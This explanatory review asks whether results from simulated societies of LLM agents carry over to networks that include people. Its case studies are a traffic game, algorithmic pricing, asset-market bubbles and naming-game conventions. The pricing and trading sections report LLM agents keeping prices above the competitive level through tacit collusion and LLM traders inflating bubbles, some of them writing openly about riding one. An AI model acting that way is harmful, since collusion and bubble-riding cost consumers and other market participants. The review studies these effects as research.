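# When findings from agent-only societies transfer to mixed human and AI networks

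## What changes when people join a network of AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce more of it. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts repeatedly in an environment, with instructions, some memory and a set of possible actions, such as posting a message, quoting a price or editing a file. Researchers now run populations of these agents and watch what develops. In an agent-only society, every member is an AI agent and the members affect one another. The society runs in a closed experimental environment called a sandbox. Agents in sandboxes have settled on shared names for objects, kept prices high, cooperated, and learned to cheat from one another.

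Agents that do real work usually deal with people as well as other agents. A mixed network is a population in which people and AI agents interact and can influence one another, and its agent share is the fraction of members that are AI agents. A sandbox finding transfers if it holds in a stated mixed network. The network must be stated because a finding might hold with one person among twenty agents but not with ten people. Sandboxes are deliberately simple, and leaving people out is one of the simplifications. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how simplifications create blind spots. For example, testers who give an agent only a few tools may never learn that it cannot choose sensibly among many.

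A traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how much that omission can matter. Commuters choose between two identical roads every round. A trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all of them pick the same road. A daily message names the road that was less crowded the day before, and one version adds a warning that many drivers will see the same message and switch. Populations of 50 agents, all running on one small GPT model, averaged 64 minutes with the message alone and 95 with the warning. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same road round after round, although any one of them could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who saw the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes. When 15 agents and 5 people shared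 the roads, the average was 71 minutes.

### Stand-ins for people, or agents as themselves

The agents' traffic jam could support the claim that people would behave this way or the claim that AI agents do. The first treats each agent as a stand-in for a person, and the second treats it as an AI system in its own right. The jam looks wrong as a forecast of human traffic, since none of the all-human groups produced one. That comparison is loose, because the human and agent sessions ran at different times and with different incentives. The jam holds up better as a finding about agents, within limits. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also moved away from the advised road after the warning, but they never got stuck on the other one. Neither did the original GPT model once the researchers switched on its reasoning. A newer GPT model at its default setting got stuck even without the warning.

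AI agents used as stand-ins for people can fail because they are poor copies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines a common safeguard called validate-then-simulate, in which researchers compare model answers with human answers where they have both, then rely on the model alone where they have no human data. The second step is weak because agreement on the old questions does not establish agreement on the new ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points to a more specific defect: models collapse to high-probability responses and so understate how much people differ. In the traffic game, for example, 98 of 100 agents but only 11 of 120 people took the advised road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds under the warning. The other people ranged from following the advice occasionally to following it habitually, and that spread may have kept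 the roads balanced.

None of this affects the claim about agents in their own right. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues for studying LLMs as social actors because their outputs shape individual decisions, which add up. If competing pricing algorithms keep prices high, shoppers pay more whether or not human sellers would have done the same. But a claim that is true of agents can fail once people join. In the rooms with five people, the agents avoided the advised road just as they had in the sandbox, but the jam shrank because the people took the empty road.

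### The roles people take

The people in the traffic game were peers. They had the same moves as the agents and competed for the same road space. People in other roles have different positions in the network.

An owner instructs an agent and bears the consequences of its actions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) divides this role by what the agent does in a three-player bargaining game, with the underlying model held constant. An advisor recommends moves that the person can accept or ignore, a coach criticises moves that the person proposes, and a delegate acts on the person's behalf. Employees were owners in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents bought, sold and negotiated for them in a week-long classified marketplace in the company's San Francisco office. A customer deals with an agent that works for somebody else, as people did in Anthropic's earlier Project Vend, where Claude ran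 a small business from the same office.

Reviewers decide whether an agent's work goes any further. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) point out in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that human gatekeepers of AI sub-networks were peripheral in research on all-human and all-AI groups but become structurally central in mixed ones. One reviewer who sees every output may matter more than a hundred peers. People can also take part as hidden operators, who write or steer what appears under an agent's name. A mixed network with hidden operators can look agent-only from outside.

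The share of agents in a network captures only part of this. In a marketplace where every buyer and seller uses an agent, agents make all the trades, but their owners still set the instructions and bear the losses. The traffic game gives some idea of the possible losses. In the rooms with 15 agents, human seats averaged 44 minutes and agent seats 80, so if each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have done much worse than the human players.

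### Direction, size and mechanism

A finding can transfer in direction, meaning that the effect points the same way in the mixed network. It can also transfer in size, which is more demanding. Or its mechanism can transfer, meaning that the same process is at work even if the measured result differs.

In the traffic game, the agents' behavior transferred to mixed groups even where the crowding it caused did not. Ezaki and colleagues measured imbalance as the distance between a road's share of traffic and one half, so 0 is an even split and 0.5 puts everyone on one road. With the warning in force, imbalance was 0.47 among agents alone and 0.09 among people alone. In rooms of 20 with 15 agents, it was 0.26, so the crowding transferred in direction but at a little over half the size. In rooms with 5 or 10 agents, it was 0.07 and 0.09, no worse than among people alone. The agents in those rooms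 still followed the tip at most 2% of the time on average, so the mechanism had transferred intact, but the human drivers offset its effect on imbalance.

A finding can also fail to transfer when agents and people behave alike in separate groups. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests LLMs as simulated people in operations management, warns that a model may match a human treatment effect for the wrong reason. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that a model that reproduces an aggregate trajectory can still be inadequate for designing an intervention. Reciprocity may be where this problem arises. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return a favour. People may feel entitled to exploit an agent even when it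 faithfully plays a cooperative strategy. A rule that sustains cooperation among agents by rewarding past kindness may therefore be much less effective in a mixed network, even if agents and people cooperated at the same rate when apart.

Whether a finding transfers also depends on the kind of task. Hemmatian and colleagues sort collective tasks into competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion and collective decision-making, and caution that a claim well established for one kind may be untested for another.

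### Why the mixture can fall outside both pure cases

It is natural to expect a mixed network to land somewhere between the all-human result and the all-agent result. Simple arithmetic shows that it need not. Suppose the members of a large network meet in random pairs, and let *a* be the agent share. The chance that both members of a pair are agents is a², the chance that both are people is (1−a)², and the remaining 2a(1−a) of pairs are mixed. Write Y_AA, Y_HH and Y_AH for the average outcome in agent–agent, human–human and mixed pairs. The average over the whole network is then

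Y = a²·Y_AA + 2a(1−a)·Y_AH + (1−a)²·Y_HH

A sandbox measures Y_AA and an ordinary human experiment measures Y_HH. Neither contains any information about Y_AH.

In a hypothetical network, two agents who meet score 4 each, two people score 3 each, and an agent and a person score 2 each. If the network has equal numbers of agents and people and they meet at random, the average score is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75, which is lower than in a network of only agents (4) or only people (3).

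| Agent share | Mixed pairs | Network average | Average for a person | Average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.0 | – |
| 0.1 | 18% | 2.83 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 3.63 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 4.00 | – | 4.0 |

The mixed network does worse than a network of only people until two thirds of its members are agents, and it does worst when one third are. When 90% of members are agents, 18% of pairs are still mixed. The overall average of 3.63 looks good, but people average only 2.1 because nine in ten of their encounters are with agents.

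If Y_AH lies between the two pure values, so does the network average, whatever the share of agents. If it lies below both, some mixtures will do worse than either population alone, and if it lies above both, some will do better. Experiments have found mixed groups that do worse than both pure kinds and others that do better. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), mixed pairs playing a picture-description game finished at about 70% accuracy, against 93% for two people and 99% for two AIs. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) found that hybrid groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups at guessing a hidden word.

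### When people change their behaviour

The formula keeps all three Y values fixed as the share of agents changes. It assumes that people treat each other, and agents treat each other, the same way they did in the pure populations, and that a mixed pair fares the same whether agents are rare or common.

Ezaki and colleagues tested an assumption of this type directly. Their game isn't played in pairs, so they varied how many of the 20 seats went to agents. People alone had followed the tip 51% of the time and agents alone 3%. If both kept to those rates in mixed groups, a group of 15 agents and 5 people would put about 15% of its traffic on the advised road, for an imbalance of 0.35. The imbalance would be 0.23 with 10 agents and 0.11 with 5. The observed values were all lower, at 0.26, 0.09 and 0.07. People followed the tip more often as the number of agents rose, 65% of the time with 5 agents,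 83% with 10 and 91% with 15. They did so without knowing how many agents were in the group, since their average guess at the agent share stayed between 63% and 69% whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%. They probably just noticed which road was quick.

That adjustment helped, but others do damage, even to dealings that involve no agent. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if both cooperate. The partner was always a simple program, which the researchers described to some participants as a bot and to others as a human. Everyone then played a real person. In the first of two experiments, with 2,053 participants, those who believed they had just played a bot had about half the odds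 of cooperating with the new person, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier behavior. So Y_HH can fall when agents arrive. If it dropped from 3 to 2.5 in the invented network with equal numbers, the average would fall from 2.75 to about 2.63 with no change in any encounter that included an agent. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* found something similar across five studies with 7,917 people, in which sharing earned people less trust when they shared with bots.

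Y_AH is also unstable, because it depends partly on what people think they are dealing with. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of this belief. Its 2,234 participants divided points in groups of three, with some players labelled AI to their opponents. Humans made every decision, yet in mixed groups players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. The gap was nearly twice as large when the other two players were both labelled human (22p) as when only one was (12p). Describing the AI as a delegate acting for a human did not clearly shrink the gap. An agent-only sandbox could not have revealed this penalty, because it comes from how people respond to the AI label.

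The reach of such effects is less certain. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in a game where players saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the AI label did not. The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) finds that people are less prosocial towards agents than towards other people, but trust them about as much and do about as well on joint tasks with them. The fixed-behaviour formula is probably most reliable where people cannot single out the agents or have little reason to treat them differently. Elsewhere it is more useful as a baseline, and the gap between its prediction and the observed result measures how much the members adapted.

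### Why human-like agents are not enough

In the position paper *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people cannot assume that more humanlike agents will produce a realistic society. Their first point is that developers tune and judge individual agents mostly on whether their text sounds right for the role, but many different decision rules can produce equally convincing text. An agent that talks like a worried voter may not respond to a new tax as that voter would.

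Li and Tao's second point is that collective outcomes also depend on what the environment allows, rewards and makes visible. This would be true even if every agent were a perfect copy of a person. The same population with the same preferences can reach very different outcomes under different moderation policies, recommendation algorithms or voting rules. A simulator in which agents only exchange messages has no separate component for these features, so they end up in the prompt or in incidental code. Writing a policy announcement into every agent's instructions, for example, assumes that everyone has heard it. Li and Tao want researchers to specify who sees what, who acts when and how actions change the environment, and then to vary these one at a time to see whether the conclusion holds.

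Li and Tao argue that no improvement to an agent's inner workings determines how information reaches it or who enforces the rules. They are replying to researchers who see the fidelity of individual agents as the main bottleneck and the environment as secondary. Others worry that explicit rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations and reduce the agents to narrators. Li and Tao acknowledge this tension, but argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions to where nobody can inspect them.

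Li and Tao confine their argument to agents that represent people, and they report no experiment of their own. Their point about surroundings seems to apply just as well to agents studied in their own right, and the traffic game provides evidence for this. Ezaki and colleagues kept the model and the roads the same in populations of 20 agents and varied only how many received the warning. The rest received plain figures for the previous day's travel times. The typical trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned, and 95 with all twenty warned.

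## Markets with pricing algorithms and AI traders

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition authorities worry that pricing software could learn it. Most of the evidence that software can learn it comes from simulated markets where no people set prices.

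### Prices in agent-only markets

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews simulations of pricing algorithms. In one of the most cited, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had pricing programs compete over many rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

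The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*, where the situation is typically the prices both sellers charged last time. After each round the program adjusts the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[profit + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the prices a′ available next. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this one's. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random. Nobody instructs it to collude, but because the situation includes the rival's last price, it can learn a rule such as "charge a high price if both programs did last round, otherwise a low one".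 Once two programs follow that rule, undercutting is no longer profitable.

Researchers dispute how robust collusion between pricing algorithms is. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and others in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down outside the market where the programs had trained. They also see little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing software.

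LLM agents can also keep prices high, without any such training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A pair told to maximise long-run profit settled about 22% above the competitive price, while a pair told to care only about the short run settled at roughly the competitive price.

Whether LLM sellers keep prices high also depends on the set-up around the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested LLM agents against copies of themselves. Agents that saw the raw record of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and only periodically issued a set of probabilities over possible prices, moved towards the competitive level. The claim that LLM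 sellers collude is therefore too broad even for markets without human participants.

### When people decide whether to delegate

Simulations of pricing algorithms usually leave out a firm's decision to use one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) includes that decision in an experiment with 300 participants, who each ran a firm with one rival. Every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated consumers each bought one unit from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal, but none paid more than 4. Production cost nothing. After each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing, and everyone played five games, with a new random pairing for each.

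A hundred participants set every price themselves. Another hundred could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but then could not intervene until the next one. The last hundred could take the algorithm's advice, which they could override in any round.

The algorithm came from an earlier experiment by Tobias Werner, a team member. It had learned its strategy by Q-learning against other programs, and the strategy stayed fixed during this experiment. It starts at a price of 4 and stays there as long as both firms charge 4. After any other outcome it drops to 1, and it returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1.

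This makes undercutting a bad deal. Two firms that both charge 4 sell 30 units each and earn 120. A firm that charges 3 instead sells to all 60 consumers and earns 180. In the next round the algorithm charges 1, and the undercutter must also charge 1 to restore cooperation, which earns it 30. Over the two rounds, colluding is at least as good if

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

Each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95, so colluding is worth 234 and undercutting is worth 208.5. Participants practised against the algorithm before the paid games. Those who could use the algorithm also read that it was designed to maximise their profit and resist exploitation. Normann and colleagues expected the algorithm to raise prices.

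| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using the algorithm, first game | – | 70% | 86% |
| Firms using the algorithm, fifth game | – | 47% | 77% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Full delegation raised prices in the first game, but by the fifth game prices were highest where people had no algorithm. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across all games and both algorithm treatments. The evidence that advice lowered prices is solid. The final price gap between full delegation and no algorithm is less certain because it is significant in a regression but not in a simpler rank test (p = 0.11).

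Profits show where collusion held and where it failed. These are averages per round over all five games:

| Who used the algorithm | Full delegation | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 120 each | 69 each |
| One firm | 57 for the user, 95 for the rival | 61 for each |
| Neither firm | 50 each | 70 each (few cases) |

When both firms delegated fully, the sandbox result held perfectly, with a price of 4 in every round. But after the first game, both firms delegated fully in only about a quarter of the markets in that treatment, and about half of the markets were mixed.

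### Undercutting and overriding

In the mixed markets, many people who kept manual control first checked whether their rival was using the algorithm. If it was, some charged 3, then 1 to reset the algorithm, then 3 again. Normann and colleagues found this cycle in 44 of 127 mixed markets. Only about 27% of the manual players cooperated with the algorithm throughout. A manual player who follows the cycle exactly earns 105 a round and leaves the firm using the algorithm with 15, whereas each would earn 120 by cooperating. In practice, firms using the algorithm earned about 21 a round in markets with this cycle, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets.

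Normann and colleagues conclude that people were willing to give up profit to beat the other firm. That is plausible given how much practice they had, but some of the undercutting may have been ordinary misjudgment. The same paper cites an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program whose strategy they knew. The design removed any concern for another person's earnings, and most people still defected too often.

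Undercutting made the algorithm less attractive. In the first game, 59% of the firms that delegated and met a manual rival earned less than the average firm in an all-manual market. Delegating was still more profitable on average, whatever the rival did (120 versus 95, or 57 versus 50). But a participant who had just earned 21 a round could easily conclude that it wasn't.

The mixed markets do not fully explain the reversal, though. The two firms' combined profit is 60 times the market price, so profits in the fifth game imply an average price of about 2.9 where one firm delegated and 1.4 where neither did. People who never had access to the algorithm averaged 3.12. Prices in mixed markets were therefore only a little lower than in ordinary human ones, and the big drop came in markets where both people set prices by hand, as people did in the treatment with no algorithm. If those manual markets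 had also averaged 3.12, the overall price under full delegation would have been about 3.2, slightly above the human baseline. The pair-mixing formula would not have predicted the drop in manual markets, because it assumes that people's behaviour towards each other stays the same.

Normann and colleagues suggest several reasons why prices were low when people competed with each other. Those who declined the algorithm may have been more competitive from the start, since their markets had lower prices in the first game. Testing whether the rival was a machine could spoil cooperation with a person. And people who had been in an undercutting cycle, on either side, may have become less willing to cooperate afterwards.

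Advice failed for a different reason. Most people chose to use the algorithm, and both firms used it in 62% to 72% of markets, but they did not follow its recommendations closely. Depending on the game, they accepted a recommended price of 4 only 50% to 79% of the time. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. Charging more prolonged the price war, because the algorithm did not recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1. A low-price phase that should have lasted one round lasted three on average in mixed markets. When it ended, people followed the first recommendation to return to 4 only 37% of the time.

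### When the experimenter assigns the algorithm

Other experiments have found that algorithms raise prices even with people in the market. Normann and colleagues cite Werner's earlier study, Normann and Sternberg (2023) and Schauer and Schnurr (2023) as examples, and note that the researchers decided which firms used an algorithm in all of these experiments.

Werner's study makes the cleanest comparison because it used the same market and the same algorithm. Firms earned about 2,120 each per game when both used the algorithm and 1,313 each when people ran both. In a mixed market, the firm with the algorithm earned 1,190 and the person earned 1,577. Combined profit was about 5% higher in mixed markets than in human ones, which implies slightly higher prices. Adoption might stall because the algorithm raises a firm's profit if the rival also uses it (2,120 against 1,577) but lowers it if the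 rival does not (1,190 against 1,313). Normann and colleagues showed participants these numbers. Anyone who thought the rival had more than about an 18% chance of using the algorithm could expect to earn more by using it, but many participants still declined.

People can also collude fully with a machine. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 40 students competed against an algorithm in a market where firms choose how much to produce and the price rises when they produce less. Each firm earns a profit of 40 if both produce the competitive quantity and 69 if both produce the minimum, which makes the price thirty times higher. The algorithm chose its output so that its gain above 40 would be about 1.3 times the student's. A student could then earn the most by producing the minimum, for a profit of about 65 against the algorithm's 73. This was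 slightly less than the 69 from an equal split but much more than the 40 from competing, and the students ended up colluding fully.

The two algorithms differ in how easily a person can beat them. In Normann and colleagues' market, undercutting put a person far ahead of the rival at a small cost. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm continually adjusted to stay ahead, so a student who refused to collude mostly gave up money. The students also could not switch the algorithm off or ignore its advice. An algorithm designed around human rivals may therefore sustain collusion that one trained only against other programs cannot.

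The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues report that Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% once both had adopted pricing software. Local monopolists' prices did not change, which suggests that the software weakened competition. Normann and colleagues note that when only one of the two stations adopted the software, margins stayed close to those under human pricing.

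The 28% is consistent with the delegation experiment, although firms chose whether to adopt in both. It applies to markets where both firms had adopted, and when both firms in the experiment delegated fully, they too kept prices high, at 4, the most consumers would pay. The treatment's average price was lower because in most of its markets at least one firm did not delegate fully. The sandbox finding seems to transfer to markets where every seller hands over control, even though people own the firms and buy the product, but it transfers poorly where people compete against the software or keep overriding it. A station manager who bought software to avoid setting prices by hand is probably less inclined to interfere than a student whose only task in the experiment is to choose a price.

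### Mixing different kinds of software

Pricing algorithms can differ from each other as well as from people. Most simulations of collusion have an algorithm compete against a copy of itself, but real competitors may use different models, instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, in experiments where every competitor was software.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
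|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped | 2% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
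| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Most of this fits standard theory. A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting than it expects to lose later, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure with Q-learning to the program not recognizing the LLM agent's cooperative pricing as a signal. But agents can still collude when they differ. When a larger model met a smaller one, the larger set a high price, the smaller followed, and prices ended up almost as high as between identical agents.

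*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also found that mixing different models does not necessarily prevent collusion. Five LLM sellers, who could message one another, traded with five LLM buyers. Groups with both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average price of 89.4, between the all-GPT groups (91.4) and the all-Claude groups (88.6). The mixed groups also had the highest average profit, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

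These results give reason to expect weaker collusion in mixed markets, because a person differs from an LLM agent in patience, attention and aims all at once. The evidence is indirect, since none of the sellers was human. The delegation result may not apply to LLM agents, because its algorithm followed a fixed rule that people could learn to work around, while LLM agents can adapt. When Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues set LLM agents against simple programs that kept undercutting them, the agents quickly learned to set a high price for the undercutter to follow, which kept prices above cost. LLM agents might respond to human undercutters in the same way.

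### Asset markets that look too calm

In the pricing experiments, tests with only algorithms overestimated how high prices would stay once people took part. In asset markets, agent-only tests could instead underestimate a risk. When people trade a simple asset in the laboratory, they regularly produce bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then crashes. If AI traders don't produce bubbles, an agent-only test could make a market look safer than it is.

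In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a market separately with LLM agents and with people, who bought and sold a share for 30 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Across 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value. In markets of 20 identical agents, it was typically less than 1 away for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 away for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models.

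Even in these LLM-only markets, Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles followed by crashes, and GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a crash. When the researchers mixed all six models, one of three markets had a noticeable bubble. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use LLM-only markets to mimic or pilot human ones. The results are also already dated as a description of AI traders, because newer models have replaced all six.

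Newer evidence is much less reassuring. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a market where six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts themselves determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and that is its price if everyone forecasts 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. In an earlier experiment by Hommes and colleagues, five of six human groups produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

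Four of the models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. The other ten never did, and three of those, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini Flash models, stayed at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a rising trend but can't settle on the true value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when its reasoning was switched off. The difference from Henning and colleagues' results may be due as much to the design as to the models, since Saxena's agents forecast prices instead of trading. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also reports bubbles in a market made up entirely of LLM traders, some of which wrote openly about riding the bubble.

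A model that resembles people in one respect can still be a poor stand-in for them. Qwen3-14B matched the human groups fairly well on how often bubbles formed and how high they went, but not on timing. Its bubbles took about 7 periods to peak, compared with nearly 16 for people, and then about 9 periods to lose half their height, compared with 3. A regulator who used the model to decide how quickly to halt trading in a crash would get the timing badly wrong.

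### People trading alongside algorithms

Experiments that combine people and trading programs have had mixed results on whether the programs calm a market. The clearest success came in an extreme case, where no bubbles formed. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2013) put one person in a market with five programs that always traded at the asset's true value, and told the person so.

Bubbles may also be smaller just because people think a program might be trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested this with groups of six human traders. They told some groups that everyone was human and others that an algorithm might be taking part. No algorithm traded in the groups they compared, but bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought one might. The effect cannot have come from anything a program did, so no agent-only market could have shown it. Farjam and Kirchkamp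 suggest that people may expect algorithms to be more rational, or may find trading against them less exciting.

That result has not held up everywhere. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments. In Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), a similar announcement made no difference to prices. In Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), a program that traded on price discrepancies made mispricing worse when people did not know it was there. People's beliefs about the other traders seem to matter, but no one can yet reliably predict how.

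Asparouhova and colleagues let participants launch simple trading robots, choose the robots' settings and keep trading by hand. The researchers expected this to reduce bubbles, because setting up a robot forces a trader to plan ahead. Robots took part in between two thirds and four fifths of all trades, yet bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading. Sudden crashes and surges were more common in the early rounds. The study gives a reason to doubt that a high agent share makes a market behave like an agent-only one, since people still chose what the robots would do.

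The programs in these experiments followed fixed rules, whereas an LLM trader may change its approach in response to the people around it. Agent-only results suggest how this could happen. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different models. Only two of the models produced bubbles when trading with their own copies, but bubbles formed in about half of the mixed market's 50 runs. Saxena and colleagues then placed a single stable model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash started by forecasting a price of 60, earned less than they could have, and switched to following the trend. Gemini did so by predicting the other traders' forecasts, and earned about two thirds more per period than GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini's more cautious forecasts dampened the price swings. Gemini's made the bubbles shorter and sharper, although it had always forecast 60 in a market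 of its own copies.

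## Shared names and conventions

A convention is a choice that members of a group keep to because others do, such as driving on the left or using a common name for an object. Members benefit from making the same choice, and it hardly matters which one. A person who joins a network has little reason to break its conventions, whereas sellers in a market gain by undercutting one another. One might therefore expect findings about conventions to transfer better than findings about prices.

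### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which members of a group meet in pairs and try to pick the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with populations of 24 LLM agents. Every agent in a population used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. Each meeting has four steps:

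1. A program draws two agents at random and shows both the same ten letters, in shuffled order.
2. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's pick.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the meeting to its memory, which holds the picks and scores from its last five meetings and nothing older.

The instructions describe a game with one other player and do not mention a population, and no agent earns anything extra for group-wide agreement. Even so, whole populations settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, they did so by about round 15. With Llama 2, the oldest, they took longer. With Llama 3, populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations that could choose any of the 26 letters.

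People also form shared conventions. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, ran a naming game online, and Penn Today's *Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise* (2015) reported that groups of 24 strangers reliably reached consensus if the researchers structured their meetings in the right way.

LLM agents often agree on a convention, but not always. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared a range of models, two of which never formed a convention. The rest did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple rule-following agents of the classical naming game, which typically need about 2,000 meetings.

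### A bias that appears only in groups

When Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice of names to two letters, Q and M, agents with empty memories picked each about equally often. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

The bias came from how the model responded to its own history. An agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but neither habit favoured M. The bias appeared at the third meeting, among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. That made M slightly more common, so agents matched on M more often, which made it more common still. Testing only an agent's first choice would not have revealed the bias.

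Llama 3 populations also chose M every time, and Llama 2 populations chose it in 36 of 40 runs. Claude populations chose it in 26 of 40, which could happen by chance alone.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. The tipping point is the share of these dissenters needed to overturn the convention.

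| Model | Dissenters needed to overturn M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on the name Q drifted to M without any dissenters. In Llama 2 populations, only a two-thirds majority could displace M.

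The published human result to compare these with comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Pairs typed a name for a picture of a face, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. After each group had agreed on a name, members working for the researchers began pushing another. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the minority that failed.

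Claude's 21% looks close to the human figure, but this could be partly a coincidence. A human minority succeeded if more than half of the other members adopted its name, whereas the agents had to reach almost complete agreement. Centola and colleagues' model of the game also predicts that groups with shorter memories are easier to tip. Their participants behaved as if they remembered the last 9 to 13 meetings, while the Claude agents remembered five.

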